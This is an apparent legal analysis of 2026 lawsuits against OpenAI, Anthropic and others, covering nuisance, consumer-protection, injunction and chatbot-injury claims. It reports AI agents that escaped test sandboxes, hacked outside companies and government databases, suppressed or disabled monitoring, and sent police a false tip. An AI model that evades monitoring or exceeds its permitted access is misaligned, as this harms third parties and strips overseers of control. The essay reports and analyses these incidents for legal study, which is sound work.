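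In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court would want to know the dates, because only incidents before the July attack would show that OpenAI had prior notice. It would also ask how serious the incidents were, since "loss of control" might cover both an agent that briefly opens a forbidden file and one that breaks into a government database.

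Timing also limits what OpenAI's later publications can prove. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Neither document shows what OpenAI knew in July. They are better evidence that the danger continues, which matters because Bonta wants a court order about future conduct.

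Bonta also quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If he offers their statement to prove that the danger was real, the former employees would normally have to testify.

### Warnings combined with assurances

California contrasts these warnings with OpenAI's assurances. The state's Attorney General says that the company promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems meant to keep a model away from the outside world. He alleges that it also claimed to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He argues that these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

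The warnings show that OpenAI knew what its models might do. The assurances support a claim of deception, because a reader would have concluded that the company had the danger under control. Suppose a chemical company announces that its new solvent can explode, but that an engineer checks the tank every hour. If the tank explodes after nobody has checked it for a week, the announcement proves that the company knew of the danger and misled its neighbours. Without the claim about hourly checks, the neighbours would struggle to call the company dishonest, though they could still call it careless.

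The combination also makes two obvious defences harder for OpenAI to argue. If it says it was always frank about the danger, Bonta can cite the assurances. If it says it sincerely believed its tests were safe, he can cite the warnings and the signs from the weeks before the attack.

OpenAI can reply that a court should read its warnings together with its statements about safety measures. A company that describes a danger and explains what it is doing about it has not promised that nothing will go wrong. The exact wording will therefore matter a good deal. "We take security seriously" is too vague to be false, but a court can check a statement that staff watch every test. The state's claim is easier to prove under California's unfair competition law than as ordinary fraud, because Bonta must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public but need not find a customer who relied on it.

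### What SB 53 requires

A developer might conclude that it should publish its warnings and leave out the assurances. The largest developers can no longer do that in California. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires them to publish:

- a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets round human oversight
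- a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of those risks and the part that any outside evaluators played

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how the company manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a hacked company could not sue under it, but the company could quote the documents in a suit on other grounds.

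SB 53's separate rule on reporting accidents reportedly did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The duty applies only if the incident killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and the attack had done neither. Reports under this rule go to the state rather than to the public.

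KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. This is a more debatable explanation than the harm threshold, because the exclusion concerns a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking.

The gap gives OpenAI little protection in court, since a company can be careless even if it has no duty to report the result. But it helps explain why Bonta turned to two older, much broader laws.

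### Public nuisance and unfair competition

Bonta is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Classic examples are polluting a river and blocking a highway. A state can ask a court to order abatement, which means ending the nuisance and sometimes paying to repair its effects. According to Boone, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties.

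The public nuisance claim suits a state because Bonta can rely on the threat to critical infrastructure as well as the harm already done, and he doesn't have to add up one victim's losses. The claim is much less useful to private victims. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in some special way, so a claim by a household that lost its electricity along with the rest of the city would probably fail.

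A company's knowledge can be central to a nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a finding of public nuisance against three companies because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing that it was dangerous. A developer's warnings could be used to show similar knowledge. Other states' courts have been more cautious. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product.

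OpenAI's testing resembles the factory more than the painkillers, because the company's own operations reached other people's computers. The state's case is weaker on whether OpenAI interfered with a public right, because a break-in at one company is ordinarily a private wrong. The California Attorney General answers that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. He argues that almost anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next.

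OpenAI can argue that these tests benefit the public, because nobody can learn how dangerous a model is without testing it. KQED reports that OpenAI switched off the safety filters to measure its models' hacking ability accurately. This is a good defence of testing, but not of poor monitoring. The precaution Bonta has in mind, a more secure test with somebody watching it, would have kept most of the benefit.

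Pusateri also told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's account of its own four incidents supports his factual claim. But the argument could also hurt OpenAI's legal defence, because if every laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI had too.

OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December, because California gives a defendant 30 days from receiving a lawsuit to respond. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated in his 22 November newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags".

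### How a claim after a release would differ

The attack came from OpenAI's own testing, with no customer or criminal involved. This makes causation unusually simple to prove, because OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. If a criminal had carried out the attack, the victim would first have to prove which model the criminal used.

Safeguards would also matter more after a release. Bonta accepts that OpenAI tries to reduce the risks of its public models by adding the protections it removes for tests. The company could therefore argue, much as Anthropic could about Fable, that the public received a different and safer system. A claimant would answer that the July attack showed what the model could do if somebody got past those protections.

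The claimant would still need to show what was wrong with the release. Courts generally do not let a claimant prove carelessness on one occasion by proving it on another, so a badly monitored test in July would not establish that OpenAI carelessly released a model in November. However, the July attack could prove notice, because by November OpenAI had already seen its models attack an outside company.

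California's suit could help later claimants by making OpenAI's internal documents public. If the state wins at trial, other claimants could also ask their own courts to treat some of the findings as established. A settlement would probably help them much less, because companies often settle without admitting anything.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's case bears more directly on release because it concerns a product the public already uses. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped a gunman prepare a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. Injured users allege similar harms in private suits. The complaint's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure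 to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

One part of the complaint is headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them". The statements Uthmeier quotes vary greatly in how well they match the harm.

| Statement | Match with the alleged harm |
|---|---|
| Altman, 2015: AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Poor: Florida's claims are about suicide, violence and addiction |
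| Altman, quoted in 2023: a reason for nervousness is AI that "could hack into computer systems" | Poor in June, though more useful since the July attack |
| OpenAI, technical report on the GPT-4 model, 2023: the model may give "advice on committing crimes" | Close to the claim about the shooting |
| OpenAI, post about the GPT-4o model, April 2025: its answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Close to the claims about suicide, but published after Adam Raine's death |

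The Florida Attorney General uses even the vaguest warnings to support the claim of defective design. He argues that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT might cause harm up to and including human extinction, "yet they chose to release their product anyway". A jury would remember that argument, but a judge may well limit its use, because a risk of extinction is not the defect that allegedly injured people in Florida.

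The warnings also create a difficulty for Florida, because Uthmeier claims that OpenAI failed to warn people about ChatGPT while quoting a report in which OpenAI warned that the model might advise criminals. OpenAI can cite the same page in its defence. Florida will probably answer that parents do not read technical reports, and that OpenAI's message to parents was that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". As in California, OpenAI gave both a warning and an assurance, but in Florida's case they reached different readers.

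Florida's evidence for gross negligence is more specific. Uthmeier alleges that Altman overruled staff who had asked for more time, and that OpenAI then moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut testing from months to one week. The team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process was "squeezed". If Florida can prove this, it would have evidence that the company disregarded a known risk. But it would also have to show that longer tests would have revealed how the model talked to suicidal users, which is a different subject from catastrophic risk.

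Much of this material comes from news articles, and Florida will need better sources for it at trial. The Florida Attorney General quotes an unnamed employee's complaint that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The state would probably need that employee to testify. An email to the board from Jan Leike, who led one of OpenAI's safety teams, is more promising. He wrote, while he still worked there, that the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else". The similar criticism he posted online when he left would be harder to use.

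OpenAI first tried to move Florida's negligence suit to federal court. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous". In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, Mealey's, 2026). The judge found that complete preemption did not apply. Under that doctrine, federal law takes over a subject so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim as a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law defeats particular claims.

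### Florida's request to stop new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the lawsuit continued. He wants to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

By then Florida had much more of OpenAI's own material to cite. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion lists several cases in which OpenAI said its models had bypassed restraints, including the attack on Hugging Face. Florida also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, which OpenAI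 would point out.

Uthmeier also challenged Altman over his public statements, saying he could join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down". *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. This seems to overstate the evidence, since a company that discloses accidents has admitted that its controls sometimes fail, but not that it has no control.

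OpenAI's main reply was that it had already paused the training of its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. OpenAI can argue that the court does not need to order a pause the company has already begun voluntarily. Florida can answer that the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and that it would not have paused if it had thought its existing safeguards were adequate.

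Florida's larger problem is that the motion goes well beyond the June complaint. To get a temporary injunction, a state normally has to show that it is likely to win on its claims, and most of the claims in the complaint are about conversations with ChatGPT. An order against offering ChatGPT to minors would fit those claims, but an order covering every new model would rely much more on the nuisance claim and on events after Florida sued. The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

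### The eight states' suits

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as consumer protection cases. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks.

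OpenAI's assurances of safety matter most in these cases. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, as saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it encourages people to hurt others. The company's warnings and internal research may also help prove that it knew of the risks it allegedly kept from consumers. A state that wins on this basis can collect penalties without showing that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim, which is one of the harder parts of a negligence claim.

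States have good reason to think this approach can work. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But consumer protection law would do little for victims of a cyberattack. If a power company were attacked, its customers may never have used the attacker's model or read anything its developer wrote, so they would struggle to claim that the developer deceived them.

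The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. As in Florida, those states may find it difficult to persuade a judge that misleading statements about a chatbot justify an order about future models.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Saying that "no system can be perfect" would help the company if a state accused it of promising complete safety, but calling its protections "industry-leading" invites comparison with competitors' products. When Claims Journal described the suits again in mid-November, it mentioned no ruling in any of them.

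## The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from building more capable AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. Most of the harm they fear has not happened, so their case relies heavily on what the companies' leaders have predicted.

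Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Plaintiffs often quote a company's warning only to prove what the company knew, but these nonprofits also want the court to accept the warnings as true. A company that disputes the danger may have to contradict its own chief executive.

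### What the order would stop

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups have asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. They have also asked it to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable models. This second request is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

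Neither request would take a product off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three days earlier and could go on selling it. The remedy therefore fits the evidence poorly, because the incidents in the complaint all involve existing systems. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the groups list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, both of which news reports attribute to OpenAI's agents. They also cite reports that Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip and got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. A judge troubled by these incidents might order better monitoring, as California wants, without restricting future models.

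The groups argue that the companies do not understand or control their present systems, so more capable ones will be worse. Their complaint names five practices as unlawful. Two concern things that have allegedly happened: deploying systems that hack other people's computers and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. A third, developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at most mental tasks), concerns the future. The last two, recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, concern both past events and the future.

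### The executives' predictions

The complaint's opening pages quote more than a decade of statements.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | AI in general |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, now of OpenAI | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | A future system |
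| June 2015 | Altman | AI will probably lead to "the end of the world" | AI in general |
| October 2016 | Altman, OpenAI | He prepares for survival, partly in case AI attacks people | A future system |
| April 2023 | Musk | AI could cause "civilization destruction" | AI in general |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could help someone carry out a large biological attack | Systems then two or three years away |
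| April 2025 | Google DeepMind, research paper | AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity" | A future system |
| September 2025 | Amodei | There is about a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | The whole industry |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, amended share filing | Insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Present and future models |

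The groups also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on misuse of AI in "cybersecurity and biorisk" and on keeping control of superintelligence. His concern about misuse could apply to models now on sale. So could Amodei's 2023 warning, since the two or three years he spoke of have passed. But none of these statements is about a specific product.

Some of the most striking quotations are the weakest evidence. Altman made both of his 2015 statements before he and others founded OpenAI that December, so the company can object that they are not its own. Musk was already running SpaceX in 2014, but it was a rocket company, and he was probably not speaking about AI as part of his job there. The groups could still offer these remarks to show what the two men believed. Google DeepMind's paper or Anthropic's filing would be better evidence that the danger is real.

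Altman's line about the end of the world may have been a joke. Tamlyn Hunt, who brought an earlier suit against OpenAI in Hawaii, quotes a fuller version in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* and concedes that Altman "was probably joking". Altman's February 2015 blog post is much harder to dismiss as a joke.

Amodei's 25 per cent covers every developer and has no time limit, so it is not the probability used in the Hand formula. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that he also gave a 3 in 4 chance of things going well. The court would need to know how much the order would reduce the risk. If other developers built the same systems two years later, stopping these five might mostly postpone the risk.

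A more recent warning would be more useful to the groups because it gives a time frame and describes a kind of attack, which makes it easier to argue that the harm is close. In September 2026 Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

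### Who may sue

California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its "unlawful" branch lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another law. The nonprofits base theirs on public nuisance, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The companies will probably argue that this sidesteps the special-injury rule, which limits private suits over a public nuisance.

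Since 2004, the unfair competition law has also required a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Such spending counts if the group was protecting a mission it already had and did not spend the money on the lawsuit itself.

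Irreplaceable will therefore need records of what work it gave up and when. A group founded to warn about AI may find it harder to show that its warnings took more resources than it would have spent anyway. In federal court, all four might have failed at this stage, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions.

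### Whether the feared harm is certain enough

A California court can stop a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the groups do not have to wait for a catastrophe. But in *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), where property owners feared that jet fuel tanks beside an airport would explode, a California appeal court held that fear of a future injury could not by itself support a claim for private nuisance.

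The Supreme Court of Illinois was more willing to act early in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground might sink and release them. The court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste because it thought a substantial injury was highly probable, even though no one had been hurt yet and the state's environmental agency had issued permits. Justice Ryan wrote separately that a smaller probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe.

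Ryan's approach would greatly help the nonprofits, but it is hard to limit. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $100 million. A judge could justify almost any order this way, and so would probably insist on solid evidence of the probability. That evidence would be harder to get than in *Wilsonville*, where experts could study the soil, the mine and the chemicals, because nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet.

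*the ai x risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by someone who is not a lawyer, says that American law tries to stop people from repeating roughly the same behaviour that has already killed. The dispute is then over what counts as the same behaviour. The post compares AI development to shoddy work on a safety-critical system, or to keeping a dangerous pet without restraining it properly. The pet comparison has become stronger since the attack on Hugging Face, because an owner whose dog has already bitten someone cannot dismiss the risk of another bite as speculation. But the attack is poor evidence that AI will kill everyone.

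In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt similarly finds the evidence of control failures credible and the claims about existential threats speculative. He also objects that the groups treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. Society manages the risks of aircraft and medicines even though nobody can predict them with complete certainty either.

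Companies have attacked predictions of this kind before. PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'* quotes Microsoft's objection that the plaintiffs did not identify "any harm they individually suffered". In 2024 a federal judge dismissed another long privacy suit against OpenAI and Microsoft but allowed the plaintiffs to file a shorter version, reminding them that a court is not a town hall meeting. The nonprofits can cite real incidents, but the defendants will probably make the same objection to the passages about extinction.

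If the groups lose because the harm is too uncertain, the ruling would do little to weaken a later negligence claim. A court may refuse to halt a business over a real but improbable danger and still find that danger foreseeable after someone is hurt. The companies' arguments could even help later claimants, because a company that argues in this suit that its safeguards can control its models may have to explain that argument to a jury after an attack.

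### Whether a court may halt an industry

Lawyers were already doubtful before the nonprofits sued. Law360 reported their views under the headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". One reason for doubt is that a judge might consider the decision a matter for elected officials. OpenAI first responded to Hunt's federal suit by arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt had asked only for a pause on OpenAI's products in one state until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed, which is much less than the nonprofits want. A court can compare a company's conduct with its promises without writing a policy for the industry.

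California judges can also decline an unfair competition case if the requested order would make them do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court upheld a refusal to police nursing home staffing levels, which the state's health department already supervised. The nonprofits can reply that no comparable agency decides which AI models may be built. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for outside safety checks, but it has no compulsory timetable or penalty.

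The wording of the order would also make it hard to apply. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than the old one, and a company facing punishment for contempt of court would need to know whether that counts as "more capable". The second request has a similar problem, since research into making models safer often also makes them more useful. The judge would probably need a panel of experts to supervise five companies for years.

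Supporters of the suit think the alternative is worse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that executives admit they "cannot reliably control" the technology but keep developing it. The nonprofits argue, in a passage quoted by Claims Journal, that no industry has a right "to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

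Competition between the companies gives the suit its best practical argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down much unless the whole industry does. But competitors who agree to slow down take a legal risk, and Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally made such an agreement. A court order would bind all five companies at once without requiring them to agree, though it would not bind developers outside the case, in China or anywhere else.

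A complete freeze seems unlikely. A narrower order about monitoring agents or securing tests would be easier to justify, because it would address harm that has already occurred. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Formal answers were not due until mid-December at the earliest.

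### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic had much less choice about what to say in the filing that the nonprofits cite than executives have in interviews, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing this must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes the main risks of the investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable to buyers if the statement is false or leaves out a required fact that a reasonable investor would consider important, even if the company was careful.

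By mid-November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If it sold them at $70 while hiding a serious danger, and the price fell to $50 when the danger came out, buyers could claim up to $16.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Congress has given companies a safe harbour for many forecasts, but it does not cover initial public offerings.

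Anthropic would therefore risk liability to its investors if it stayed silent about these dangers, but disclosing them gives evidence to anyone its models injure. Injured people could easily use the S-1, because it is an official statement by the company to outsiders and so should satisfy even California's narrower rule of evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that people could misuse Anthropic's models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". That warning would help the victims of an attack on a power grid much more than anything in the April announcement about Mythos.

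Anthropic also could not safely describe every danger as merely possible. In 2021 a federal appeal court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that privacy problems might occur when it allegedly knew that one already had. A developer whose models have already broken into other organisations' systems faces the same difficulty, and the more precisely it describes what happened, the stronger the evidence that it had notice of the danger.

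Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Anthropic could argue that lawyers list every conceivable risk and that a jury should not treat each one as a prediction. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thinks it understates the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. A claimant would probably ignore the filing's length and read two or three sentences from it to the jury.

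Anthropic wrote in October, and repeated in substance in its amendment of 10 November, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. The statement concerns the size of a loss, not its probability, but it is very useful to nonprofits seeking an injunction. Courts usually refuse an injunction if money paid afterwards would be an adequate remedy, and Anthropic has come close to admitting that there might be nobody able to pay.

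Other passages could suggest a motive for taking risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning that extra safety testing could weaken the company's competitive position. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, the first practice that the nonprofits want the court to declare unlawful. Anthropic can answer that every precaution has drawbacks and that investors were entitled to know about them.

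Government officials review an S-1 before the shares go on sale, but that does not make them responsible for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

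## Chatbot injury suits: internal warnings already before the courts

Unlike the nonprofits, plaintiffs in the private chatbot suits are suing over harm that has already happened, and they rely much more on what companies allegedly knew internally. These suits concern suicide and violence, but they are the best guide so far to how courts treat a developer's knowledge once somebody has been hurt.

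### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out seven claims against OpenAI and Altman. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets Adam's estate bring the claim he could have brought himself.

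The Raines allege that OpenAI shortened its safety tests to release GPT-4o in May 2024, and that managers overrode recommendations to delay the launch. Florida makes similar allegations. Both suits face the difficulty that longer tests might have examined dangers other than the ones at issue.

Another of the Raines' allegations relates much more directly to the harm. They say that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 with a rule to refuse questions about self-harm. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, the company allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

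If this is true, the parents do not have to devise a safer design, because OpenAI had already used one. OpenAI can respond that a blunt refusal might make a person in crisis feel worse, and that the new instruction also told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The reason for the change may therefore matter more than the change. A memo citing psychiatrists' advice would help OpenAI, while one about keeping users in the app longer would help the Raines.

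OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). This defence is weaker if the company expected the misuse, because product law generally requires companies to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. A company that writes instructions for conversations about suicide plainly expects users to have such conversations.

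No jury has heard any of this yet. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The order paused all the cases until a judge took charge of the group. Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge by August, when he approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coverage of the cases mentions no trial date for the Raines.

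### The Tarasoff decision

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline and never stopped it. That would be knowledge about a particular user, as well as about the product's general risks. A company that knows its product might harm some users should test it and design it carefully. If it knows that a particular user is in danger, or is dangerous, it may have to intervene.

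The leading case on dangerous individuals comes from a university clinic. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

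In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim or calling the police.

The decision relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient to make an exception to the general rule that nobody has to control or report another person's behaviour. The court soon limited the exception. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a violent teenager who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn the neighbours because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A later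 California statute likewise limits therapists' liability to serious threats of violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

The facts of one recent case against OpenAI are close to those of *Tarasoff*. In April 2026 a woman sued the company because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). By then OpenAI had the names of both the user and the person at risk, whatever it had known before the suit.

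### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother, then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but she opened a second one.

Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting began suing OpenAI and Altman in California in April. Another 30 suits followed in September, after OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to British Columbia's premier (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The claims include negligence and aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming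 OpenAI In School Shooting*.

The warning in these suits is about one person. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the user's account thought the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

A hypothetical example shows why some threshold is necessary. If a chatbot has 800 million users and one in a million is planning violence, that is 800 people. An automated detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else would flag 720 people who are planning violence and about 80,000 who are not.

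- correctly flagged: 90% × 800 = 720
- wrongly flagged: 0.01% × 800 million = about 80,000

Fewer than one flagged user in a hundred is dangerous, so a company that reported them all would send the police to about 80,000 innocent people. If human reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent users and kept 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 800 innocent and 648 dangerous users would remain, so nearly half of those reported would be dangerous. The reviewers' alleged recommendation is therefore much stronger evidence than the automated flag.

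OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds.

The main argument concerns duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the psychotherapist's duty and says that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI's position is stronger because California's courts and legislature have kept the duty narrow. *Thompson* would also be an obstacle to Stacey's claim unless the conversations showed whom the shooter meant to attack.

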